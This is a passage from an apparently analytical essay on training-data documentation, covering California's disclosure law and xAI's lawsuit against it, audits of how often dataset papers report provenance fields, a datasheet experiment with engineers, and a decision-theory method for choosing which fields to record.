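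Other answers are too vague to help a user much. "Common Crawl" doesn't specify which extractor OpenAI used, and that choice can affect whether tables are preserved. "Keyword rules" could mean a short list of unambiguous terms or something as crude as C4's blocklist. Under "other sources", OpenAI says that experienced professionals created examples of office work for the model, but it doesn't give the number of people or their instructions, and the template doesn't require either.

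Even a date can be ambiguous. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Californian disclosure put the start of its data collection at around 2018. OpenAI's European summary includes crawled data from 2013, before the company existed. Both dates could be right if one refers to OpenAI's own collection and the other to pages someone else had archived earlier. A date field should specify which it records.

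The first Californian disclosures are just as general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists the sources as public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that Anthropic's document was more structured and explained more, but neither company named specific datasets. Goodwin expects other developers to follow the two companies' example. If they do, these documents may have more influence on how much detail developers disclose than the wording of the law, which never defines "high-level".

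### Contents without reasons

Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that more detail of the same kind would not solve the problem. A list of a dataset's contents doesn't explain why its makers chose them, and people can't contest a decision they don't know about. Orr's main example is web crawling. Several large developers run their own crawlers, but outsiders don't know how the crawlers discover pages or which pages they fetch first. Earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older English-language pages from heavily linked institutions.

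He also objects that makers build datasets by trial and error but afterwards document the process as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides the points where they could have chosen differently.

The crawler example is convincing, but it supports recording methods as much as reasons. A user who knew the rule for choosing pages could predict which ones are missing without knowing why someone adopted it. Reasons are most useful when dataset makers borrow a choice from another setting, as C4's makers did with a search engine's blocklist. A user who knew where the list came from would see that nobody had designed it to select training data.

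Some consequential choices are made for no particular reason. For example, the markup in Books3 came from the default settings of a conversion program. If a law required an explanation for every step, a developer might invent the kind of tidy story that Orr criticises. Dated records made during the work, such as old versions of the code and of the annotation instructions, are harder to rewrite afterwards.

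Existing laws require developers to give reasons for a few of their decisions about training data. California requires them to state the purpose of any data cleaning, and Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers design choices and assumptions. In practice, developers can easily meet the California requirement with a phrase such as "to improve quality", and the answers under Article 10 will go to regulators.

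### Trade secrets and free speech

Developers also have reasons to disclose little about their training data. xAI (now called SpaceXAI), which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company argued that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that the law would give this value to competitors. xAI later added, according to Popular AI, that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

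The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted since 1984 that trade secrets can be property. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, nevertheless thinks that xAI's claim on this ground is weak. If xAI had invented an unusually good method of filtering text, it could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the method, and a high-level summary requires no more than that. Sokhansanj (2026) adds in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that if the state accepts the general statements that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal a trade secret.

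xAI's position also has some merit. The law covers systems released since 2022, and a company can't undo a past release to avoid a new duty. Hattingh also concedes that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in, say, food ingredients. But he lists several uses for the information. For example, dates show where a model's answers may be out of date, and sources help researchers judge whether someone could have planted harmful text or whether test questions leaked into the training data.

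In its free-speech claim, xAI argues that California is forcing it to speak. It wants the court to apply "strict scrutiny", which would require the state to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California wants a more lenient test for factual statements about a product. The Knight Institute supports the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that accurate information helps people make decisions as consumers and citizens. If the judges adopted strict scrutiny and found that California's law fails it, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. But a spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, says xAI's chance of winning is "probably pretty low".

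In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He applied an intermediate test and found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard arguments on November 18. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so the constitutional questions may stay open even after the court rules. Developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

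California's best defence of its law is that it requires so little detail. That may save the law, but it also makes the summaries less useful. A developer can write "We filter our data" without revealing a secret, but the statement tells a downstream user almost nothing. The DataComp-LM experiments give downstream users a reason to want to know which examples were used to train a quality filter, but competitors would want that information too.

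The conflict is much weaker for other fields. A rival would seem to gain little from learning that a developer's comments end in 2017, or that annotators judged replies without the thread. Developers may withhold some information more from fear of lawsuits than from fear of competitors. Orr notes that copyright litigation gives developers an incentive to be vague, and a detailed list of sources could help a copyright holder sue. This motive is understandable, but it applies to sources and has little bearing on dates or annotation instructions.

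One compromise is to disclose trade secrets to regulators but not to the public. Hattingh thinks this could meet part of the public interest, and Sokhansanj points to SB 53, a California law on the most advanced models, which lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. A regulator can investigate a suspicious filter, but it can't advise every clinic or forum that is choosing a model. Developers could tell those users what effects a secret step had without revealing how it works, for example by reporting the share of documents in each dialect that passed a filter.

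## Are the fields filled in, and do users act on them?

Standards and laws can require a field, but it prevents harm only if the dataset's maker fills it in and a later user reads it and makes a different decision because of it. Several audits have counted how often makers fill in these fields, but fewer studies have observed what users do with the information.

### What dataset papers report

CroissantMiner provides the most detailed count. Arda and colleagues recorded which of 30 Croissant fields the makers of 102 datasets had covered in the papers describing those datasets. These are the results for the three families of provenance field:

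| Family | Field | Share of papers that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection context | How the makers collected the data | 100% |
| | Collection period | 26% |
| | Missing data | 13% |
| Processing | Preprocessing (cleaning and formatting) | 94% |
| | Later changes to the data | 69% |
| | Filling of gaps | 4% |
| Annotation | Annotation protocol | 93% |
| | Analysis of annotation quality | 67% |
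| | Labels per item | 57% |
| | Annotator demographics | 43% |
| | Annotation platform | 34% |

Nearly every paper describes data collection, preprocessing and annotation in some way, but far fewer give specific facts such as dates and numbers. The clearest gap is the collection period, which about three in four papers omit, even though every dataset has one and it takes only a few words to state.

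Other low figures are harder to interpret. A paper may not mention filling gaps because its dataset had none, and a dataset labelled entirely by software has no annotator demographics to report. When a field is blank, a reader can't tell whether it doesn't apply or nobody recorded the information. Dataset makers could make this clear by writing "none" when there is nothing to report.

Arda and colleagues mostly chose papers behind heavily downloaded datasets on Hugging Face, which hosts more than 500,000 public datasets. Many obscure datasets probably have no paper, so coverage across the whole site is likely to be lower. However, the figures may miss information published elsewhere, because the team counted only what was in the papers. Just 24% of the papers include a licence, but some of the other datasets may have one on their download page.

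A filled-in field can still contain little useful information. For MMLU, a test of knowledge, the accepted answer for annotator demographics is "Graduate and undergraduate students", with no country, age or subject. For the CADS dataset, the collection period is 2007 to 2024, which doesn't show whether most of the data is old or recent. Similarly, a short description of who did the labelling can count as an annotation protocol. This helps explain why 93% of papers have one even though most imaging competitions and most annotated language datasets don't provide the labelling instructions.

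### Other audits

Scientists outside machine learning also describe how their data was made more often than they describe its limits. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues used a language model to examine 4,041 papers about datasets, published in two science journals between 2015 and June 2023. Of these papers, 97.4% described the collection process, and 97.1% of those with annotated data described how people or software had made the annotations. Only 8.1% discussed limits on generalisation, meaning uses or settings for which the data is unsuitable. That share rose from 3.3% in 2016 to 12.4% in 2022.

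Documenting such limits can be very useful. One dataset on human movement came with a warning that two participants with amputations had room for only ten electrodes, and that three had asked to stop early because they were tired. Without that warning, someone training a model to control artificial hands might blame the model for errors that came from the recordings.

Arda and colleagues, by contrast, found limitations in 95% of the papers they audited, but CroissantMiner counts any known limitation, whereas Giner-Miguelez and colleagues looked for limits on use. Authors in machine learning are also more used to writing a section on limitations. In the science journals, the well-covered subjects were the ones that publishers explicitly requested in their guidelines, so asking for a field probably makes authors more likely to fill it in. Neither audit measured how detailed the answers were.

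Coverage is worse where makers write their own description page, which Hugging Face calls a dataset card. Arda and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Yang, Liang and Zou in which makers completed the cards' responsible-AI sections less than 2% of the time. *Navigating Dataset Documentation in ML*, an earlier version of that analysis, found that people's opinion of a card's overall quality depended heavily on how fully it described the dataset's content. A card could therefore make a good impression without warning readers about unsuitable uses.

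In December 2025 NeurIPS reported on the first year in which its dataset track required Croissant files. In the initial submissions, 11.9% of the files had no licence, 4.9% had no description of the dataset and 3.5% had no web address. The responsible-AI extension, which includes provenance fields, was still optional that year, and very few authors used it.

Auditors have examined licences more closely than any other field. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace the origins of AI training data, reported in 2024 that hosting sites often omit a dataset's licence or list the wrong one. An auditor can find such mistakes by checking the listing against the original licence. Collection periods and annotation protocols may contain just as many errors, but they are much harder to check because there is often no second document to compare them with.

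### Do readers agree on what the documentation says?

Even experienced readers can disagree about an answer that is plainly there. The people who checked CroissantMiner's draft answers rated each one "correct", "partially correct" or "not correct". Arda and colleagues measured how often these judgments agreed using a statistic called Gwet's AC1:

AC1 = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

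Like Fleiss' kappa, Gwet's AC1 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, but it estimates chance agreement differently, which matters when one answer is very common. Suppose people mark 90% of drafts correct and 5% in each of the other two categories, and two people agree on 85% of the drafts. The chance agreement used in kappa is 81.5%, so kappa is only 0.19. The chance agreement used in AC1 is about 9%, so AC1 is 0.83.

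| Field | AC1 |
|---|---|
| Whether the makers still update the dataset | 0.96 |
| Filling of gaps | 0.93 |
| Preprocessing | 0.46 |
| Analysis of annotation quality | 0.45 |
| Publisher | −0.09 |

Readers agreed least about the open-ended provenance fields. Although 94% of papers describe preprocessing, readers often disagreed about whether a summary of that description was right. Two developers who read such a paper separately could easily come away with different ideas of what happened to the data. Agreement was high for filling gaps, but mostly because readers agreed that the papers didn't mention it.

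The result for publisher has a simpler cause, which a better definition would fix. Some people took the word to mean the website that hosts the dataset, while others took it to mean the conference or the authors' employer.

### Letting a model fill in the form

Language models could save dataset makers much of the work by reading a paper and filling in the fields. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that do this, scoring each answer from 0 to 1. They gave a 0 when a system missed an answer that was in the paper or supplied one that wasn't, and they didn't count fields that the system correctly left blank.

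The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 overall and cost about 13 cents per paper. It scored 0.84 on the annotation protocol, 0.79 on preprocessing and 0.74 on the collection period, but only 0.55 on labels per item. Models released since the test may do better.

The systems also tended to fill in fields that the paper had left blank. Arda and colleagues don't give a rate for this, but the scores on one field show that it happened. Only two of the 88 test papers said how the dataset's makers had filled gaps in the data, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.12 on that field. A system that gets any credit on those two papers can score that low only if it also invents answers for at least two others.

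Of the problems people flagged in the drafts behind CroissantMiner, 43.0% were incomplete answers, 19.5% were information in the wrong field and 9.7% were invented answers. But invented answers may do more damage, because users who would ask the maker about a blank field have no reason to ask about a plausible answer. The risk is greatest for fields on bias and social impact, where a model can write something reasonable about almost any dataset.

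Making a system more cautious can also make it miss answers. One version kept a long answer only if it found a supporting quotation in the paper. It left blank 14.8% of the long fields that the papers did answer, compared with 2.4% for the simple version using the same model. Arda and colleagues therefore suggest using the software to write a draft that the dataset's authors check before they submit a paper. The authors can then also add information that the paper omits, which software can't extract.

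### Facts that nobody can supply later

Once a dataset's makers have moved on, someone else may have to document it. Costa-jussà, Creus and colleagues (2020) tried this for machine translation in *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets*. They wanted to document widely used collections that had no datasheet, starting with EuroParl and News-Commentary, and expected that people who used the data but hadn't made it would do the work.

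They therefore removed the questions about how the makers acquired the data, who collected it, what the collectors earned and how long collection took. They also removed every question about preprocessing, cleaning and labelling, because an outsider would most likely know nothing about these unless the makers had published the details. People could still add anything they knew.

Users can answer many of the questions added in the new template by examining the files, such as what format the data is in, whether the text is formal and whether it contains slang. Others concern the release, such as where the user obtained the dataset and when it first appeared. The template is therefore strongest on facts that a later user could find without it and weakest on processing and annotation, which users often can't work out from the data.

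Costa-jussà and colleagues predicted what outsiders would know but didn't test this by asking people to answer the original questions. Determined researchers can sometimes recover a lost fact. Swelam and colleagues traced the UCR datasets to their source studies, and Ding and colleagues reconstructed the incomes in the Adult dataset. Both projects relied on older sources that someone had kept. If a dataset's maker has deleted the web page that gave annotators their instructions, it may be impossible to recover them.

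Facts about a dataset also quickly become harder to record. Its maker can write down a filter's settings in a minute while running it, but a year later may have to search old code and guess which version produced the released file.

### An experiment with and without a datasheet

Researchers have to watch people work with documentation to find out whether they act on it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, watched 23 machine-learning engineers do this. In the exercise, a chain of jewellery stores wanted software to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. The engineers had 25 minutes to decide, while thinking aloud, whether and how to use a set of 171 photographs.

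Boyd had chosen the photographs to be unrepresentative. About 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. All the engineers received the photographs and a description of the problem, and 11, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It explained that the photographs reflected the mostly white and male users of the website they came from, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to their use. Afterwards Boyd asked increasingly direct questions, ending with one about ethical or legal issues.

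| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Among engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. But the groups were small, and if datasheets made no difference, random assignment would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

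The recordings make the effect more believable than the numbers alone do. Ten of the 11 engineers opened the datasheet without encouragement, although three remarked on its length. Four of them raised their first issue while reading it. One of these four saw the name of the source website and reasoned that "whatever the demographics are for Photobucket, that's what I can expect in here". A collection field is supposed to make this inference possible. The photographs actually came from Flickr, a similar website, but the engineer didn't know that Boyd had changed the name.

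An engineer without a datasheet called the same photographs "almost uniformly distributed". In principle, anyone could have found the imbalance by counting the faces, but a written warning was still useful to people in a hurry.

Boyd's results are less clear about whether datasheets changed what the engineers would do. Four of them considered finding a different dataset, and all four had a datasheet. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But the recordings allow many such comparisons, and Boyd's research questions were about noticing and understanding problems. Some of the engineers' plans also emerged only in the interview. Engineers in both groups suggested collecting more photographs to correct the imbalance, and one without a datasheet considered stopping the project.

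Two findings should worry supporters of datasheets. Every engineer without a datasheet named an ethical issue once Boyd asked, so a manager who asks "Do you see any problems here?" might achieve much of the same effect with almost no work. And one engineer found the datasheet's existence reassuring because it suggested that someone had probably already discussed the concerns. That engineer still read it critically, but a busier person might not have.

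The exercise was also easier than most real cases. Face recognition in shops raises obvious ethical questions, and the sessions took place in July 2020, during protests over race and policing in the United States. The datasheet stated the main problem outright, while a real one might mention only the data's source and leave readers to work out the problem themselves. Participants also had no deadline or client. Boyd tested the datasheet as a whole, so the experiment can't show which fields helped, and it provides no evidence about annotation instructions or most processing steps.

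### What makers and users say about documentation

Other studies have relied mainly on interviews. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people at one large technology company. Each participant then answered all the datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, and discussed the experience in a second interview.

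The participants thought documentation was useful, mainly for finding datasets and introducing colleagues to them. But they cared more about whether they had approval to use a dataset than about whether they should use it or what might go wrong. They also didn't connect the datasheet questions with responsible AI, even though responsible AI was one of the main reasons for inventing datasheets. Many struggled to imagine what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know, and when they couldn't answer a question, they usually didn't ask anyone.

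This may explain why so many filled fields are uninformative. Someone who doesn't know why a form asks about annotators has no reason to write more than "students". Heger and colleagues recommend explaining how each characteristic of a dataset might lead to harm. The participants also wanted software to do as much as possible. Gebru and colleagues, however, left the answers to people so that dataset makers would think about them. Software could reasonably fill in dates and file counts while people explain the choices.

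Heger and colleagues warn against reading their study as an evaluation of datasheets, because they gave participants all the questions at once, after the dataset existed and without the usual guidance on when to answer each one. Chang and Custis (2022) interviewed 24 practitioners in a wider range of organisations for *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*. They also studied the difficulty of producing documentation rather than its effect on later users.

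The NeurIPS reviewers are unusual users because reading the documentation was part of their job. In the 2025 survey, 69% of respondents found automated reports on the metadata useful or very useful, and 11% had judged datasets from the papers alone. Only 155 of about 2,700 reviewers took part, and they may have been more conscientious than the rest.

### Failures in the field

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to connecting records with harm. It is based on interviews with 53 people building AI for fields such as health, farming and road safety, with 23 working in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in African countries. The interviews were about "data cascades", in which an early problem with data causes a series of later ones. 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more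 in a single project.

| Cause of the cascade | Share of practitioners | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Messy or changing conditions in the physical world | 54.7% | Harm to the people the system served, complete failure of the model, abandoned projects |
| Too little knowledge of the subject | 43.4% | Harm to the people the system served, costly rework |
| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Costly rework, a change of data source, leaving the project |
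| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Discarded data, wasted time |

Poor documentation was the least common of the four causes, affecting 11 people, and the only listed consequences were lost data and lost time. This is only weak evidence that missing records are not a major source of harm, because people can report only the problems they know about. Practitioners usually discovered documentation problems by chance while checking examples by hand, so other projects may have had similar problems that nobody noticed.

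Better collection records might also have helped with some of the other cascades. Several models for detecting eye disease were trained on clean images and failed on images with specks of dust. A note that every training image was taken under controlled conditions would have given a clinic reason to test the model on dusty images before using it.

In other cases a provenance record would have changed little. One American clean-energy team trained a model on satellite data from the north-eastern United States and couldn't use the model at the intended site, where the terrain and clouds differed. The team presumably knew where its data came from. Many practitioners had no better data available, and 74% had to collect their own from scratch. More careful testing could still help such users, but the practitioners said that clients and funders often wouldn't pay for work on data.

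### Has documentation reduced harm?

None of these studies measured whether documentation reduces harm once a model is in use. Boyd's experiment had a comparison group but ended before anyone built a model. Sambasivan and colleagues asked about real failures but didn't compare documented datasets with undocumented ones. Winecoff and Bogen's conclusion that direct evidence is limited therefore applies most strongly to the claim that reading a record helps prevent harm.

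A direct test would be expensive. Suppose that 10% of models built without good records cause a serious problem, and that good records would reduce this to 7%, a worthwhile improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 1,350 projects with good records and as many without, and would have to follow them all until the problems appeared. They would also have to keep the teams without good records from finding the information elsewhere.

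Testing people's decisions is far more practical. Researchers could offer each engineer two datasets, one of them unsuitable for a reason found only in the provenance record, such as annotators not having seen the comment a reply was answering. Half the engineers would see the field that records this, and half would not. About 40 engineers in each group would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one Boyd observed. If both groups chose the unsuitable dataset equally often, the field would not have improved their choices, and there would be little point in tracking their deployed models to see whether it reduced harm.

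## How can one work out which fields a given use needs?

A trial with 40 engineers in each group would test one field for one use. There are dozens of candidate fields and far more uses, so dataset makers have to choose most fields without a trial.

### Why the question is hard

Dataset creators rarely know what people will do with their data. In *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science*, Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026) call it futile to prepare a dataset for every possible use, partly because uses conflict. For example, someone training a weather model may want the gaps in a series of measurements filled, but someone developing gap-filling software needs them left open.

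The value of a field also depends on the other fields. If every hospital in a collection has a single scanner, a user who knows the hospital learns nothing more from a scanner field. But the date of an X-ray and the date the hospital replaced its scanner are useful only together.

One part of a dataset can also have several weaknesses at once. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. The Hausa parts that covered the fewest kinds of harm were also the most likely to be unreleased, unlicensed or of unstated size. Each weakness seems tolerable alone, and a user who reads a description one field at a time can easily miss the combination.

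Documenting a dataset takes time, and its maker usually gets little credit for it. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 experts while adapting the datasheet for health data in *Healthsheet*. Several said that the research world rewards publications but hardly rewards datasets. One pointed out that the maker of an odd dataset might prefer to hide its flaws. But poor documentation also takes up makers' time. The same interviewee had received about ten emails a day asking where to find things in a dataset.

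Long forms probably get worse answers, although the evidence is indirect. Only 10 of the 63 responses to Weigel and colleagues' survey of scientists were complete enough to use. Some scientists who gave up said they didn't know enough about machine learning, so length may not have been the main problem.

### The value of a field

*Data provenance, curation and quality in metrology* (2021) warns that people can collect large amounts of provenance data and still learn nothing from it. Its advice is to ask what the information is for before recording any. Decision theory offers a way to make this precise:

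Value of a field = expected loss of the best decision without it − expected loss of the best decision with it − cost of recording it

The expected loss is the average loss across all possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a developer finds a set of labelled comments, and there is a 20% chance that the labels are the wrong kind, for example descriptive when the developer needs normative ones. Relabelling means a loss of 15 and using wrong labels means a loss of 100, in any unit that suits both, such as days of work.

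| | If using wrong labels costs 100 | If using wrong labels costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the field: use the labels | 0.2 × 100 = 20 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Without the field: relabel everything | 15 | 15 |
| Best choice without the field | 15 | 1 |
| Best choice with the field | 0.2 × 15 = 3 | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| Value before the cost of recording | 12 | 0 |

In the first case, a developer who lacks the field should relabel to be safe. With the field, the developer relabels only if the labels are wrong, so the field is worth up to 12. In the second case, relabelling costs more than the mistake it would prevent. The developer would use the labels whatever the field showed, so the field is worth nothing and the maker wastes time recording it.

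The field's value also depends on the probability p that the labels are wrong. If the cost of using wrong labels, H, is greater than the cost of relabelling, R, the field's value before recording costs is the smaller of (1 − p) × R and p × (H − R). With the costs in the first case, the field is worth 0.85 when p is 1%, 12.75 when p is 15% and 1.5 when p is 90%. It is worth most to a developer who could reasonably either use the labels or relabel, because one who is almost sure that the labels are right will use them anyway, and one who is almost sure that they are wrong will relabel anyway.

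These figures assume that the record is accurate and that the developer reads it. If a quarter of the datasets with the wrong kind of label are recorded as having the right kind, the expected loss with the field rises from 3 to 7.25, and the field's value drops from 12 to 7.75. If only half of developers read the field, its average value halves.

### Which numbers are known?

The cost of relabelling is the easiest number to find, because an annotation company will quote a price. A maker can also estimate how long it takes to write down a date or upload a set of instructions.

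The probability that a dataset has a particular flaw is usually unknown, because few people have checked a sample of datasets against their original sources. Onuoha and colleagues found two datasets, out of about 20, whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although the makers had explained in their own papers that it was machine-translated from English. That suggests a rate of about 10% for this mistake, but the sample is small and covers only three languages.

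The harm is even harder to estimate, because it is difficult to convert outcomes such as a missed pneumonia or a silenced group of forum users into days of work. There is also little evidence on how often users change their plans after reading a field.

Rough numbers are often enough, however. If recording the field costs 1 in the first case, it is worth recording whenever the chance of wrong labels is between about 1.2% and 93%, so a maker can decide to record it without knowing whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

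The calculation also helps when the uses are unknown. The maker records the field once, and every later user can benefit. If 100 people download the comments and ten of them have a use like this developer's, the field saves them 120 in total, and the maker doesn't need to know who they are.

### Asking a panel of experts

Most lists of fields are based on judgement rather than numbers. STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health data, was unusually thorough in drawing up its list. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team reviewed existing guidance, surveyed people who work with health data and drafted 30 recommendations. The team then used the Delphi method, in which participants vote and comment on proposals over several rounds while the organisers revise them.

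| Stage | Voters | Task or result |
|---|---|---|
| First online round, September to October 2022 | 194 | Voted on the draft items |
| Second online round, November to December 2022 | 106 | Voted again after revisions |
| Third online round, April to May 2023 | 71 | Voted on one item that had come up late |
| Two-day meeting in Birmingham, June 2023 | 26 | Removed three items and added one |

The voters included patients, doctors, computer scientists and regulators. They ended with 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. The documentation items cover all three families of provenance field, including changes over time, missing data and the reasons for any modification. The item on labels covers who chose them and how they came about, but doesn't explicitly mention the annotators' instructions.

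The online votes did very little to shorten the list. The organisers would drop an item only if at least 75% of voters wanted it out, and no item reached that threshold. At the meeting, an item needed 70% support to stay in, and the 26 people there made nearly all the cuts. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that online voters may have grown tired and accepted most items, and that strong voices can dominate a meeting.

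Participants also voted on each item separately, so nobody had to give up one field to get another. Such a vote is a good way to find missing fields but a poor way to identify unnecessary ones. According to *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, the literature review behind the panel's drafts excluded government reports and anything published before 2015, though its authors doubt that older papers would have added much.

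Organisations that adopt the recommendations still have to choose which ones to follow. In *Data Fit for Health Equity*, Laws and Cockburn (2025) warn that following all of them could cost a health system a great deal, and explain that they were never meant to be applied in full in every setting. Laws helped write the recommendations. Regulators in Britain and Australia have acknowledged them, but tools for applying them are still scarce.

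### Asking the people who use the data

Interviews can show what users struggle with. The experts Rostamzadeh and colleagues interviewed worried most about unclear or scattered metadata, subjective labels, and the criteria for including patients. Their needs depended on their jobs. Machine-learning researchers asked about a dataset's contents and versions, while clinicians asked about device calibration, the sites and the patients. A panel with too few clinicians might have missed the clinicians' questions.

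The weakness of interviews is that people can want information that wouldn't change what they do. Rostamzadeh and colleagues asked whether a datasheet should describe the demographics of the research team. Most interviewees were in favour, because a team's background can influence which diseases it studies. One objected that a dataset on cystic fibrosis would still be about cystic fibrosis if everyone on the team were Black. The objection is strong for somebody choosing a dataset, who would probably make the same choice either way. The field may still help a funder who wants to know why some diseases have no dataset. Rostamzadeh and colleagues kept a version of the question and added one about expertise.

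All the interviewees said they would use a Healthsheet if a dataset came with one. This is weak evidence, because such a promise is easy to make and the researchers found participants partly through earlier participants' recommendations.

Weigel and colleagues asked users about specific projects instead of their general wishes. A working group of data managers and scientists drew up 25 criteria, and scientists rated how much each mattered in projects they had carried out. The table of ratings has seven rows, covering subjects including weather forecasts, groundwater, sinkholes and marine life.

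The scientists mostly rated it essential to know the data's area, period and resolution, and how the targets (the answers a model learns to predict) were produced and checked. Other ratings depended on the task. For example, several quality criteria were irrelevant to a team that trained a model to detect faulty sensor readings, because the model had to learn from those faults.

The ratings also depended on what the scientists already knew. Documentation was not essential to the sinkhole team, whose collaborators had helped to collect the data and could answer questions. An outsider who downloaded the same images would have nobody to ask. Users can also undervalue a field until they have had to work without it. The groundwater researchers considered rich metadata far more important in a 2026 study than in a 2022 one. Weigel and colleagues attribute this to a learning effect, although the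 method and data had also changed.

Weigel and colleagues describe the projects as illustrations rather than validation, and they don't consider whether the benefits of the criteria justify the cost.

### Working backwards from failures

A third approach is to start with a past failure and ask which record would have prevented it. Alderman and colleagues mention an algorithm for allocating health care that used past spending as a stand-in for patients' needs. Hospitals and insurers had spent too little on Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A field recording what the label measured would have given a reviewer reason to object. Pulse oximeters overestimate the blood oxygen of people with darker skin, which is a good reason to record the measuring device.

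Onuoha and colleagues also developed their list of 31 fields partly in this way. They started with the questions in *Datasheets for Datasets* and added fields when their first audit attempt ran into problems. For example, they created separate fields for who wrote a text and whether a native speaker had reviewed it, because some translated texts had careful native review and some natively written ones had none.

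Fields chosen from past failures come with a known harm and usually a known remedy, so two of the numbers in the calculation are easier to estimate. The method doesn't give the probability that a missing field will cause trouble, because nobody counts the datasets that lacked the same field and caused none. It also misses failures that nobody has noticed or that would arise in uses nobody has tried. A list built only from past failures will keep growing, because new incidents add fields but never remove them.

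### One answer for the whole dataset or one for each part?

A field can be accurate for a whole dataset but misleading about the part someone wants to use. *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech* (Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2022) presents XTREMESPEECH, a set of 20,297 social media passages from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya. Local fact-checkers collected the passages and labelled them as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. The makers published the definitions and a full data statement, which is much better documentation than usual.

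They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a version of kappa for two annotators, where 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. For the whole collection, kappa was 0.23 for the three labels and 0.69 for the group that a passage attacked. Onuoha and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.13 for the Kenyan labels. If both Kenyan annotators used the three labels in the proportions found in the dataset, they would agree on about 49% of passages by chance, and a kappa of 0.13 would mean they agreed on about 56%.

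A developer in Kenya who saw only the overall figure would therefore expect better labels than the dataset contains. The figure of 0.23 should already make the developer cautious, but other totals are more misleading. Only 16 of the collection's 2,365 passages labelled as dangerous are German. The collection includes Swahili, but only 405 of its 5,181 Kenyan passages are entirely in Swahili, and the rest are in English or mix the two.

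Even the Kenyan kappa is too broad for someone moderating Swahili, because most of the passages it was calculated from contain English. It also comes from only two annotators, so one person's habits could account for much of the disagreement. Onuoha and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that the three categories don't match distinctions people in Kenya make.

Most makers report even less. Onuoha and colleagues checked 25 slices, each one language in one dataset, and found an agreement figure for only six. Some makers avoid having several people label the same text, to protect labellers from abusive material. Onuoha and colleagues accept this reason but ask makers to state it.

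The earlier calculation can show what a more detailed record is worth. Suppose a dataset has five equally large language slices and the labels in one are useless. Relabelling a slice costs 3, and using the bad slice costs 20. A user who knows only that a fifth of the labels are bad should relabel all five slices, for 15. If the record also identifies the bad slice, the user can relabel it alone for 3, saving 12.

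However, answering 31 questions separately for each of 25 slices would take 775 answers, and many of them would be identical. It makes more sense to give one answer for the whole dataset wherever it is true of every slice, and to divide only the fields that vary. A table with one row per language could hold the size, source, annotators and agreement. For X-rays, the rows would be hospitals, perhaps divided further by department.

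### Three uses

A developer can draw up a list of fields for one use by collecting known failures and asking experts and users what is missing. The developer can then test each field by asking, "What would I do differently if this field showed a problem?" If they can't name an action, the field isn't essential for that use. The table applies this test to a model that enforces a forum's rules, a model that detects pneumonia, and a general language model.

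| Field | Comment moderator | Chest X-ray classifier | General language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Add newer comments if the topics or slang are out of date | Check whether diseased and healthy patients come from different years | Find out which events the model can't have read about |
| Source | Test separately by site, country and language | Test separately by hospital, department and scanner | Use page addresses to fetch and process the originals again |
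| People in the data | Look for missing dialects | Test by age, sex, ethnicity and stage of treatment | Add text in languages or dialects that are scarce |
| Filtering | Reject data from which the maker has removed offensive comments | Check which patients the maker excluded | Compensate for what the extractor and filters removed |
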